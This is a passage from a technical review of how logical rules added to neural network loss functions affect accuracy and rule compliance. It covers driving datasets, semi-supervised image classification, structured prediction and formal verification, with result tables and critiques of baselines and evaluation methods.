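One in ten training examples at the first position breaks the rule, so a network that obeys the rule must fit the data less well, but it drives better because the rule corrects those bad examples. If the other two actions keep their 8-to-1 ratio, the cross-entropy at that position rises from 0.64 to 0.79, while the probability of the best action rises from 0.80 to 0.88.

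The remaining risk depends on how the car uses the probabilities to choose its actions. If it sampled actions from them at random, it would still hit the kerb about once in every 107 visits to the first position. If it always took the most likely action, it probably would not have turned left even without the rule.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the second method on the TORCS recordings, with a small network that predicted steering from the last two seconds of sensor readings. On both datasets, the MSE was lower and fell faster when they trained the network with the two edge rules than without them. On dataset B, the MSE did not reach zero, which they attribute to noise in the data.

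This is better evidence that rules can improve accuracy, because the loss has no additional steering term. But the researchers report only the MSE for this experiment, so we can't tell whether danger fell too. Each update also includes an extra step, so faster convergence per update may not save computing time. The researchers did not compare the two methods.

### What could have lowered the steering error

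In the two-headed network, λ does more than weight the rules. Multiplying out the logic loss gives

total loss = task loss + [λ / (1 + 2w)] × (1 − S) + [λw / (1 + 2w)] × (2 − L − R)

The term 1 − S is a quarter of the squared steering error. Raising λ tenfold therefore also makes the logic head's steering error count ten times as much, and this error helps train the shared layers. The baseline has no such term. The gain in accuracy could come from the rules, the extra training on recorded steering, or both. Testing a network with the steering statement but without the two rules would separate these effects, but the researchers don't report doing this.

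Additional training targets can improve a driving model without any logical rule in the loss. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) added heads that predict the traffic light's state and the stop line's position, and gave more weight to rare braking and acceleration. On recorded drives, the two changes together reduced the average three-second position error near traffic lights and stop lines from 0.274 to 0.247 metres. The rate at which predicted paths overshot the stop line at a red light fell from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent. But false stops at green lights, which a score based only on red lights would not include, rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent.

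A higher λ can also speed up training by making the total loss larger, which acts like a larger step size. Sudhakar and colleagues rescaled their weights to prevent this. Without such rescaling, a moderate increase in λ might help a slowly trained network for reasons unrelated to the rules, and a large increase might make training unstable.

The fall in danger is linked to the fall in error. Ghosh and colleagues note that their recordings are not noisy enough to contain dangerous steering, so a network that copied them perfectly would have a danger score near zero. Anything that made the network copy the recordings better near the edges would tend to reduce both error and danger. When the rules agree with the data, as they largely do here, a fall in danger doesn't show that the rules caused it.

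### Danger without driving

The danger score uses the same two rules as training, with the same thresholds. A lower score therefore shows that the network learned the rules, but not necessarily that the car would be safer. The rules don't limit how sharply the car can correct its course, so a car near the right edge could turn as sharply left as possible and score zero, even though at high speed this could make it spin or cross the road. A car heading off the road would also score zero until it reached the outer zone. Danger is also a sum, so it depends on how many frames lie near the edges, which makes scores on datasets A and B harder to compare.

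The researchers also report no test in which the network drove. They scored its predictions on recorded frames, where a bad prediction has no effect on the next frame. In real driving, a steering error changes the car's position, and a series of small errors can take it to places the recordings don't cover.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well tests on recorded data predict driving. They trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and compared each model's mean squared error (MSE) on recorded data with the share of trips it completed. Among the half with the lowest MSE, the correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.77 when the test data included images from side cameras and noise in the steering, which show situations away from the expert's path. Of two models with similar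 prediction errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

More recent driving systems show a similar gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for systems that plan a car's path. Across seven planners, position error on recordings and driving score in simulation had a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. According to *LaWanle* (2026), tests of safety-critical events have also found that strong results on recordings do not carry over to driving.

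Rule-based scores can predict driving performance better, but only if they measure more than caution. Across eight planners, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the driving score and a combined score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and making progress. Progress alone correlated at 0.83, and avoiding collisions at 0.45. A planner called SafeDrive had the best safety scores but ranked third on recordings and fifth in simulated driving, a drop the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The danger score in the 2018 experiment does not measure progress.

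The two edge rules might help more in actual driving than they did on recordings. The network must be able to steer back when the car drifts off course, but a program that always aims for the same position may provide few examples of this. Only a driving test could show whether the rules make up for that shortage.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiments with different values of λ, although the researchers promised to release their code and data. *Trusted Neural Network System* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by some of the same researchers, describes the method again and repeats the original results, including the harm from too high a λ, but adds no new driving test. It also proposes rules about behaviour over time, such as requiring a speed below 22 mph whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2, and a way to learn such thresholds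 from data.

Experiments with related methods in simulated driving suggest that the best λ depends on the situation. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) combined imitation of recorded driving with losses for collisions and other undesirable events. One version halved the weight on imitation, which changes the balance in the same way as doubling the weight on the other losses. The researchers believed this change helped when the car started at a higher speed. Another version, which randomly left out the imitation loss during training, learned to avoid obstacles better but passed slow cars too aggressively and sometimes grazed the edge of the road.

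*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used TORCS itself. A car learned by trial and error, and λ set how strongly a simple hand-written controller influenced its actions. Intermediate values of λ worked well, and adjusting λ during learning worked best. This resembles the 2018 result, but the controller was not a logical rule, and the experiment measured lap times rather than danger.

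*Hydra-MDP* (2024) is closer in structure to the two-headed network. One head learns to imitate human driving, and the others learn to predict how each possible path would score in simulation on rules such as avoiding collisions. In the comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, Hydra-MDP had a larger position error on recordings than the planner UniAD (0.82 against 0.73) but a higher driving score (52.8 against 37.7). The two systems differ in many ways, so the rules may not explain these results, but the results show that better driving does not require lower imitation error.

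The closest recent parallel to the original claim is *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a model on images and text to copy a driving program in the CARLA simulator. They then trained it further, rewarding it for obeying three UK Highway Code rules (on speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users) and penalising it for departing from the program's actions. On about 3,600 recorded images, the best version reduced the average steering error from 18.7 to 5.4 per cent and the throttle error from 47.4 to 19.2 per cent. The share of rule checks it passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent.

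This experiment shares two weaknesses with the one from 2018. The rule checks used for evaluation also provided the training reward, and the second stage of training rewarded imitation as well. Dagda and colleagues don't report a version trained further on imitation alone. Removing any one rule had little effect on the steering and throttle errors, which suggests that the imitation penalty accounts for much of the gain in accuracy.

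The effect of each rule on safety is also hard to isolate. Before the second stage, the model broke the priority rule in every test frame where it applied, and afterwards the best version never broke it. Leaving that rule out of the reward raised the priority rule's violation rate from 0 to 6.1 per cent. But leaving out the speed rule instead raised the same rate to 5.4 per cent, and leaving out the following-distance rule raised it to 4.4. Slowing down helps satisfy all three rules, so a model that brakes more often can improve on several of them at once.

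The best version braked in 38.7 per cent of cases when driving straight, compared with about 30 per cent for versions trained with two other methods. The extra braking could prevent collisions or cause the kind of slow driving that lowered SafeDrive's ranking. Dagda and colleagues leave it to future work to test the model by letting it drive.

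## When rules raise accuracy

Every frame in the driving data came with a recorded steering angle, and those angles already largely obeyed the edge rules. A rule adds more information when labels are scarce. This is clear in image classification, where researchers can withhold labels from a network and measure how far a rule makes up for the missing labels.

### The image experiments of 2018

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss, which is small when a network's outputs probably satisfy a rule, on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each set has ten classes, and the rule was "exactly one class is true". The researchers kept the labels for a random, balanced sample of the training images and removed all other labels. Semantic loss let one network learn from both the labelled and unlabelled images, while the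 network trained without it learned only from the labelled ones.

| Images | Labels used | Accuracy without the rule (%) | Accuracy with the rule (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 | +19.92 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.26 | 98.78 | +4.52 |
| MNIST | all | 99.34 | 99.36 | +0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 | +17.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 500 | 78.12 | 89.49 | +11.37 |
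| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 80.94 | 89.67 | +8.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.87 | 89.81 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 | +4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.96 | 90.92 | −0.04 |

With 100 MNIST labels (ten per digit), the rule removed more than 90% of the errors. With all the labels, it corrected about two images in 10,000. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with the rule and 500 labels came within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy with all the labels and no rule. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures are averages of ten runs, but each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run.

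### What the unlabelled images contribute

The rule "exactly one class" helps because a network can satisfy it only by giving one class a probability near 1 and the others probabilities near 0, although the rule doesn't indicate which class is right. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled digit a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8. The probability that exactly one of these labels is true is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If the outputs move to 0.9 and 0.1, this probability rises to 0.82, and the semantic loss falls from 0.65 to 0.20.

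Training therefore pushes the image away from the boundary between 3s and 8s. Because the same weights process every image, the boundary moves too, and it tends to settle in the gap between typical 3s and 8s, where there are few images. The few labels are then needed only to identify which group is which. This works if the classes form separate groups and the labels initially place most images on the right side of the boundary.

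When every image has a label, the network can fit the training set almost perfectly. Each label already names exactly one class, so the semantic loss is close to zero and barely affects training.

Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, found a similarly small effect on fully labelled MNIST, where accuracy was 97.78 per cent with semantic loss and 97.60 per cent without it. Another rule loss, which pulls the outputs towards an even spread over all allowed answers, reached 98.44 per cent. This was the best result from five values of λ, and it is still below the 99.34 per cent that Xu and colleagues achieved without a rule, so part of the gain may come from a poorly trained baseline. The weak baseline is more obvious on Fashion-MNIST, where Mendez-Lucero and colleagues report 87.81 per cent with semantic loss and 75.00 per cent without a rule,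 which is almost 15 points below the baseline in the table above.

### Confidence without a logical rule

A network can learn to make confident predictions without any logical formula. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes. In the example above, it falls from 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Penalising entropy on unlabelled images therefore pushes the outputs in the same direction as semantic loss.

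When Xu and colleagues replaced semantic loss with an entropy penalty, MNIST accuracy was 96.27 per cent with 100 labels and 98.32 per cent with 1,000. In both cases, the penalty achieved about nine tenths of the gain from semantic loss. With 100 labels, however, its error rate was still more than twice as high, at 3.73 per cent compared with 1.62 per cent for semantic loss. With all the labels, the entropy penalty was 0.01 percentage points more accurate. The penalty itself partly relies on the rule, because it treats the ten probabilities as shares of a single total, which assumes that exactly one class is right.

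Other methods without a logical rule had mixed results. Ladder networks, which learn partly by removing noise from their own internal signals, reached 98.94 per cent on MNIST with 100 labels, slightly better than semantic loss. On Fashion-MNIST they reached 81.46 per cent, about five points below semantic loss. Self-training, which treats the network's own confident predictions as labels, reduced MNIST accuracy to 72.55 per cent. This version kept any prediction above 95 per cent confidence as a label for the rest of training, so early mistakes could become permanent.

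The logical form matters more when the rule is complicated. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to find people, organisations and other entities in text, and the relations between them. The rules state which kinds of entity each relation can join. For example, a person can work for an organisation, but not the other way round. With few labels, semantic loss beat the alternatives by a wide margin. According to *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024), it outperformed self-training and the product version of fuzzy logic at every number of labels tested.

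*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) used this task to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of logic. Adding an entropy penalty to semantic loss improved accuracy, and limiting the penalty to outputs that the rules allow improved it further. The limit prevents the penalty from rewarding confidence in a forbidden answer, such as an organisation that works for a person, which an ordinary entropy penalty can do.

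### Paths and rankings

A rule can also help when every example has a label, if the network doesn't learn from the labels how its outputs fit together. Xu and colleagues designed two tests of this. In one, they trained a network on 960 examples to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with a third of its connections missing. The network had to mark which of the 24 possible connections formed the path, and the rule required the marked connections to form a single unbroken path between the two points.

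The other task used 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. The network had to predict how a person ordered four of the types from their ranking of the other six. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of sushi type and position, and the rule required them to form a complete ranking.

| Task and measure | Without the rule (%) | With the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paths: individual labels correct | 85.91 | 83.14 |
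| Paths: whole answer correct | 5.62 | 28.51 |
| Paths: answer satisfies the rule | 6.99 | 69.89 |
| Rankings: individual labels correct | 75.78 | 72.43 |
| Rankings: whole answer correct | 1.01 | 13.59 |
| Rankings: answer satisfies the rule | 2.72 | 55.28 |

The rule lowered the accuracy of individual labels but greatly raised the share of completely correct answers, which is the more useful measure for these tasks. In a ranking of four items, 12 of the 16 correct outputs are "no", so a network that always answered "no" would get 75 per cent of the labels right without ranking anything. The network trained without the rule scored barely higher than that on labels, and it produced the correct ranking less often than the 4.2 per cent expected from choosing at random among the 24 possible orders. The network trained with the rule was right about three times as often as a random choice.

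Requiring a complete path can lower the accuracy of individual labels, because the best guess for each connection doesn't always produce a path. If a network assigns similar probabilities to two routes when predicting the shortest path, marking only the high-probability connections may give a broken path with few wrong labels. Choosing one complete route gives either a perfect answer or one with many wrong labels.

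Satisfying the rule is also much easier than predicting the correct path. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths by 62.9 points, but the share of correct ones by only 22.9. The network mostly learned what makes a path valid, and it still often chose the wrong one.

The rule weight chosen for these tasks was also larger, with λ = 0.5 for paths and 0.25 for rankings, compared with 0.005 for image classification. This is consistent with the path and ranking rules carrying more information, although the sizes of the two losses also differ between tasks.

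### More labels and tighter rules

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, built artificial tasks that let them vary the number of labelled examples and the strictness of the rules independently. Each task had 15 yes-or-no outputs and a random set of logical rules that every correct answer satisfied. They compared an ordinary network, which predicts each output separately, with three extensions. The first turns any forbidden answer into an allowed one by changing as few outputs as possible. The second, CCN+, adds a layer that corrects the outputs one at a time in a fixed order. The third uses no rules but predicts each output given the ones before it, so it can learn from the labels how outputs depend on one another.

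| Gain in whole-answer accuracy over the ordinary network (%), by number of training examples | 80 | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed answer | +5.29 | +6.14 | +2.91 | +2.40 | +1.70 |
| CCN+ | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.59 | −0.89 | −1.31 |
| Sequential network, no rules | +8.36 | +9.40 | +6.14 | +4.82 | +3.91 |

From 400 labelled examples upwards, the rules helped less as the number of examples grew, and CCN+ eventually scored below the ordinary network. The gain was no larger with 80 examples than with 400, probably because a network with very little training makes predictions so far from the truth that the nearest answer the rules allow is often wrong too.

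The sequential network did best at every size without using the rules. In a related test, it broke them in about 1 per cent of its answers, compared with about 10 per cent for the ordinary network. The networks in the path and ranking tests also predicted each label separately. A network that could represent how the labels depend on one another might have learned much of the rule from the examples alone.

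The rule was most useful when it was moderately strict, which was also when the task was hardest for the ordinary network. The researchers measured strictness by the number of logical clauses per output. Replacing forbidden answers raised accuracy by 3.86 per cent with two clauses per output, but by only 1.60 per cent with four. A very loose rule excludes few wrong answers, while a very strict one leaves so few possible answers that they all soon appear in the labels. In one check, 3,000 examples contained about 75 different answers at two clauses per output and only about 15 at four.

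*Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis, 2026) tests rule losses, which Buleshnyi and colleagues did not, on aerial and satellite images that record many wavelengths of light. The rule was that the network's internal representation of an example should be closer to a typical member of its own class than to typical members of other classes. The experiments used 2 to 20 labelled examples per class and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight.

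Contrary to expectation, the rule's average gain did not shrink steadily as labels increased. It was 0.53 points with 2 examples per class, 0.97 with 5, 0.21 with 7 and 0.49 with 20. The gain tended to shrink with more labels in 22 of 32 comparisons, but the trend was not statistically significant for any of the four network designs. On Salinas, one of the four scenes, the rule reduced the score at six of the seven label counts.

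The design of the rule may explain this. It applies only to labelled examples and requires them to resemble others with the same label, so it adds little information beyond the labels and makes no use of unlabelled images. It can still help by organising what the network learns. In a separate test, with training and test data taken from different parts of each scene, the full method raised the score by 8.8 points for Botswana and 5.5 for Indian Pines, but lowered it by 0.6 for Salinas. These results come from only two splits of each scene.

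Rules can reduce the need for labelled data far more when they describe part of the task itself. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) trained systems to add the digits in three images. A system with the rules of addition built in only had to learn to recognise digits. Its accuracy rose quickly above 90 per cent as the training data increased from 5 per cent of the full set, while an ordinary network needed 25 per cent of the set to pass 90 per cent accuracy.

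A rule that is sometimes wrong can still raise accuracy. In *Symbolic-AI-Fusion Deep Learning (SAIF-DL)*, Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024) trained a small network to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. They added the rule "if the first number is above 0.8, answer yes". Accuracy rose from 89.3 to 92.7 per cent, and the share of cases that satisfied the rule from 78 to 95 per cent. But the rule is wrong in about a tenth of the cases to which it applies, such as 0.85 and 0.05, so a perfect network would satisfy it in only about 90 per cent of them. The rule probably helped because the network had not finished learning a very simple task, and with more training it could start to lower accuracy.

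### Larger and pretrained models

Rules seem to help larger networks less. Buleshnyi and colleagues also trained networks on labels that showed only whether a rule held for a set of hidden yes-or-no values. DeepProbLog, which uses the rule to calculate this label from a network's outputs, did better than an ordinary network when both were small. As the researchers added layers, the ordinary network caught up.

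Pretraining also changes the comparison, because a model that has learned from millions of images needs fewer labels for a new task. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the unchanged features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. With limited labels, the classifier reached 91.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 2018 network did with all the labels.

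Zhang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from six datasets, including satellite images and eye scans, with between 1 and 80 labels per class. Fine-tuning pretrained models on the labelled images alone often matched four methods that also used unlabelled images. None of the four used logical rules, but like the methods that do, they learn from the network's predictions on unlabelled images, so the large gains of 2018 would probably shrink in the same way. Accuracy did improve on most tasks when the researchers combined several fine-tuned models' predictions on the unlabelled images and used them as labels for further training.

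Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked whether training with rules is still worthwhile when large pretrained models are available. In one approach, they trained a small network together with a program containing the task's rules. In the other, they prompted a general-purpose model with a few examples to identify the digits, objects or family relationships, then passed its answers to a program.

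| Task | Best network trained with the program (%) | Best prompted model with a program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 82.3 | 50.9 |
| Family relationships in text | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| Questions about pictured objects | 75.0 | 90.0 |

The prompted models generally improved with size. On questions about pictured objects, versions of the Qwen2.5-VL model with 3, 7 and 72 billion weights scored 25, 65 and 90 per cent. Training with the program still did better than prompting on three of the five tasks. However, the prompted models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old, so those gaps may have narrowed.

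Both approaches use rules, so comparing them shows when it is worth training a network with rules, but not whether rules improve accuracy. To test that, Stein and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on the last two tasks with and without a program that applied the rules. The model was more accurate with the program than when it had to reason through each question in words. On the family questions, it also stayed accurate with the program as the number of reasoning steps grew, while the model alone fell behind. The rules helped a large pretrained model without further training, because the program applied them exactly to what the model had read.

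## Whether a rule in the loss makes outputs obey it

In the 2018 shortest-path test, adding the rule to the loss raised the share of valid paths from 7 to 70 per cent, so 30 per cent of outputs still broke the rule. That task had one rule about a small grid. On driving video with hundreds of rules, adding them to the loss improved accuracy slightly but barely changed how often outputs broke them.

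### Rule losses on driving video

*ROAD-R* is a driving dataset with 243 rules over 41 labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks on it without the rules, and more than 90 per cent of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule. The share was lowest when the networks reported every label with a value above 0.1, and it reached 99 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. Most predictions broke about two rules, as does a bounding box with no reported labels, so such boxes may account for many of the violations. But all six networks also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

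The team then added a rule loss, which sums 1 minus the rule's truth value over all 243 rules. They tried three versions of fuzzy logic, each with λ set to 1, 10 and 100. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is computed by ranking the predicted boxes for each label by the network's confidence and is higher when the correct boxes come first. To count as correct, a box must also overlap the annotated one. The table gives the scores for a required overlap of 0.5, using the best λ for each rule loss.

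| Network | No rules | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.90 | 27.97 | 27.57 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 30.79 | 29.98 | 31.03 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.67 | 29.57 | 31.78 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.48 | 30.88 | 31.63 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 30.31 | 30.24 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.54 | 28.91 | 28.47 |

The Łukasiewicz loss raised the score by 0.7 points on average, the product loss by 0.2 and the Gödel loss by almost nothing. Across all 36 comparisons, including those at a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, a rule loss raised the score in 22 and lowered it in 13. These results somewhat favor the rules, because each score with a rule loss is the best of three settings, while the networks without rules had only one. The best λ was 10 in 26 of the 36 cases, 1 in the rest and never 100.

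No setting significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. The conditions were favourable, since the team had removed every rule that any annotated box contradicted.

### Why the score can rise while violations stay

Average precision is calculated for one label at a time and depends only on how the outputs rank the boxes. The violation rate depends on which labels pass the threshold together on the same box. Halving every output would leave the ranking unchanged, but many labels would then fall below a threshold of 0.5. A network can therefore get better at ranking red lights without becoming less likely to report red and green at once.

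The rule loss doesn't use the threshold either. One of the 243 rules requires every box to contain at least one of ten kinds of agent, such as a pedestrian or a car. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the ten values and caps the sum at 1. If each value is 0.1, the rule counts as fully true and its slope is zero. But a system with a threshold of 0.5 reports no agent, which breaks the rule.

The same rule may also have worked against the task loss. A detector of this kind considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes, most of which contain only background. The correct output for a background box is no labels, which the rule forbids. In a later description of the method, the rule loss is averaged over all candidate boxes. If the original experiment did the same, the rules agreed with every annotated box but conflicted with the correct answer for most of the others. The team didn't test this explanation.

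### Correcting the predictions afterwards

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried correcting the network's predictions without changing the network itself. Whenever a prediction broke a rule, a solver searched for the label changes with the smallest total penalty that would satisfy all 243 rules. No known method solves every problem of this type quickly, but here the solver took only about a thousandth of a second.

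The simplest policy, which changed as few labels as possible, lowered the score of every network, by up to 0.40 points. Suppose a network gives a traffic light 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. Switching off either label satisfies the rule "not both" with one change, so the policy may switch off red even though it is more likely.

A better policy sets the penalty for changing a label according to how reliable the network is on that label and how confident it is in this case. If the network is equally reliable on red and green but more confident in red, the policy keeps red and switches off green. This policy never lowered a score, and its largest gain was 0.18 points. Using reliability alone worked almost as well.

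All these policies guarantee that the predictions obey every rule, at the threshold used for the correction. The share of compliant predictions rose from under 10 per cent to 100 per cent, while the detection score changed by less than half a point. Other methods build a similar guarantee into the network's output layer.

The most accurate system, RCGRU with both the Łukasiewicz loss and the weighted correction, scored 31.81, compared with 31.78 with the loss alone and 30.78 without rules. The correction added little accuracy beyond the loss, but it alone guaranteed that outputs obeyed the rules.

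### The same losses with fewer labels

In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023) explained how to fit these rule losses into a graphics card's memory. A straightforward program stores a number for every combination of candidate box, rule and label. For ten frames, 200 rules and 50 labels, this array takes about 20 GiB, and training needs five such arrays. Most of the entries are zero, because even the longest *ROAD-R* rule contains only 15 labels. Their program processes one label at a time and updates only the rules that contain it. On a card with 24 GiB, the straightforward program could handle at most 40 of the 243 rules, while theirs handled them all.

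They then trained RCGRU with λ = 10 on different shares of the labelled data.

| Mean average precision, by share of labels used | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

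The largest gain, 3.95 points, came with a fifth of the labels. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz loss still helped. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the network without rules scored slightly worse with all the labels than with three quarters of them.

When Stoian and colleagues added an equal amount of unlabelled video to the 10 per cent with labels, results improved with the product loss but got worse with the Łukasiewicz loss. Results improved with all three losses when the researchers trained the network without the rules first and added the rule loss later. The network trained this way with the product loss scored 27.24, more than the network without rules achieved with twice as many labels. The delay probably helps because a rule loss on unlabelled data tends to reinforce the network's current prediction, which is often wrong early in training.

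*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applied Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses to a larger driving dataset. The Gödel loss produced the biggest gain, which was in detecting where road users are. The rules made training about 2.75 times slower. Stoian and colleagues measured only detection scores, so their results extend the finding about accuracy but don't show whether the networks obeyed the rules more often.

### Looking for images that break the rule

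A rule loss can correct a network only on inputs where the network breaks the rule. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) applied their rules only to the training images. They withheld some of the data and made a tenth of the labels wrong to leave room for improvement. One set of rules for CIFAR-10 covered similar classes. For example, if the network assigns "car" a probability of at least 10 per cent, it should rate "truck" at least as likely as "dog".

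The product version of "if-then" raised the share of images whose outputs obeyed the rules from 48.65 to 80.51 per cent and barely changed classification accuracy (79.06 and 79.14 per cent). The Goguen version raised compliance to 88.67 per cent but lowered accuracy to 74.83 per cent. On traffic signs, with a different rule, the Łukasiewicz loss raised compliance from 49.97 to 78.43 per cent but lowered accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

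These results depended heavily on λ. The researchers trained every combination of dataset and logic with 15 values of λ between 0 and 10, then kept the value with the best combined accuracy and compliance. On CIFAR-10, the chosen value ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for Goguen. Accuracy and compliance both rose and fell as λ increased, so the results at one value are a poor guide to the results at another. With a badly chosen λ, a logic that ranks low in theory could even outperform one that ranks high. Short training runs didn't reliably identify the best λ for long ones.

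In their later comparison, Flinkow and colleagues switched to DL2's method of computing the rule loss on the worst version of each image that a search can find by altering the pixels within a set limit. They also replaced the fixed λ with GradNorm, an algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights of the two losses so that training reduces both at similar rates.

Compliance was measured both on a randomly altered version of each test image and on the worst version that a longer search could find.

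| Rule and images | Training | Rule holds, random change (%) | Rule holds, worst change found (%) | Correct class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable outputs, handwritten digits | No rule | 79.41 | 0.02 | 99.17 |
| | DL2 | 99.44 | 80.82 | 92.97 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 100.00 | 93.47 | 91.02 |
| Stable outputs, clothing | No rule | 55.81 | 0.02 | 89.79 |
| | DL2 | 99.66 | 58.14 | 79.22 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 99.55 | 86.89 | 75.23 |
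| Groups of traffic signs | No rule | 96.64 | 63.61 | 98.66 |
| | DL2 | 98.77 | 88.61 | 98.27 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 98.95 | 94.21 | 98.05 |
| Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | No rule | 64.96 | 36.96 | 62.83 |
| | DL2 | 78.23 | 61.69 | 65.54 |
| | Gödel | 65.08 | 86.08 | 58.94 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 99.97 | 97.07 | 18.66 |
| | Product | 99.93 | 13.25 | 13.06 |

The two measures of compliance can differ greatly. When trained without a rule, the digit network kept its outputs stable under most random changes but almost never under the worst-case change.

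Some rules reduced accuracy more than others. The "stable outputs" rule, under which no class probability may change by more than 0.1 when the pixels change within the limit, reduced it by between 6 and 15 points. This rule contains no information about which class is correct, and it forbids sharp changes that the network may need to tell similar images apart. The traffic-sign rule reduced accuracy by about half a point. It requires the total probability of each group, such as speed limits, to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, which a confident correct answer already satisfies.

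### Keeping a rule by never triggering it

On CIFAR-10, the Łukasiewicz and product losses produced networks that obeyed the similarity rules under almost every random change but classified fewer than one image in five correctly, when guessing would get one in ten. The rules have the form "if the network gives 'cat' a high probability, it must give 'dog' at least as high a probability as 'frog'". A network can satisfy them by giving "cat" a low probability for every image, including pictures of cats.

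Three other versions of "if-then" had the same problem. The damage was smaller with Goguen and with Gödel's second operator, which cannot lower the "if" part. DL2 raised accuracy by almost three points. These results partly reverse the theoretical ranking, which favoured the product version because it can also lower the "if" part. Here, that made the rule easy for the network to avoid.

A network can remain accurate despite this kind of evasion, as a rule about even and odd digits shows. If the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, the rule requires the even digits other than the correct one to have at least three times the probability of all the odd digits. The same requirement applies with even and odd swapped. The product loss raised compliance under the worst changes from 25.18 to 99.94 per cent, and the network classified 91.10 per cent of the digits correctly, compared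 with 91.43 per cent without the rule.

But only one half of the rule ever applied, and it applied to every image, so the network always gave most of its probability to the same set, either the even digits or the odd ones. For a picture of a 3, it could give 0.25 to "3" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. The answer is correct because "3" has the highest probability, and the rule holds because the even digits total 0.75, exactly three times 0.25. Yet a user who read these probabilities would conclude that the digit was probably even.

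In the Gödel result on CIFAR-10, the network obeyed the rules more often under the worst change found (86.08 per cent) than under a random one (65.08 per cent). A search for violations should find at least as many as random changes do, so this one must have missed many. High compliance in a test like this can mean either that the network is reliable or that the search was weak.

### What a verifier could prove

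For a small network, a formal verifier can determine mathematically whether a rule holds for every possible change within the limit, whereas a search tries only some of them. Flinkow and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on 500 handwritten digits, allowing 30 seconds for each. The rule required the network's score for the correct digit to stay above a fixed value. They had trained the networks to obey it for pixel changes of up to 0.4, and a search for violations had found none on any test image with either DL2 or fuzzy logic.

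| Training | Correct class (%) | Proved, changes up to 0.1 (%) | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 96.50 | 49.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 93.07 | 99.80 | 92.98 | 55.29 | 20.51 |
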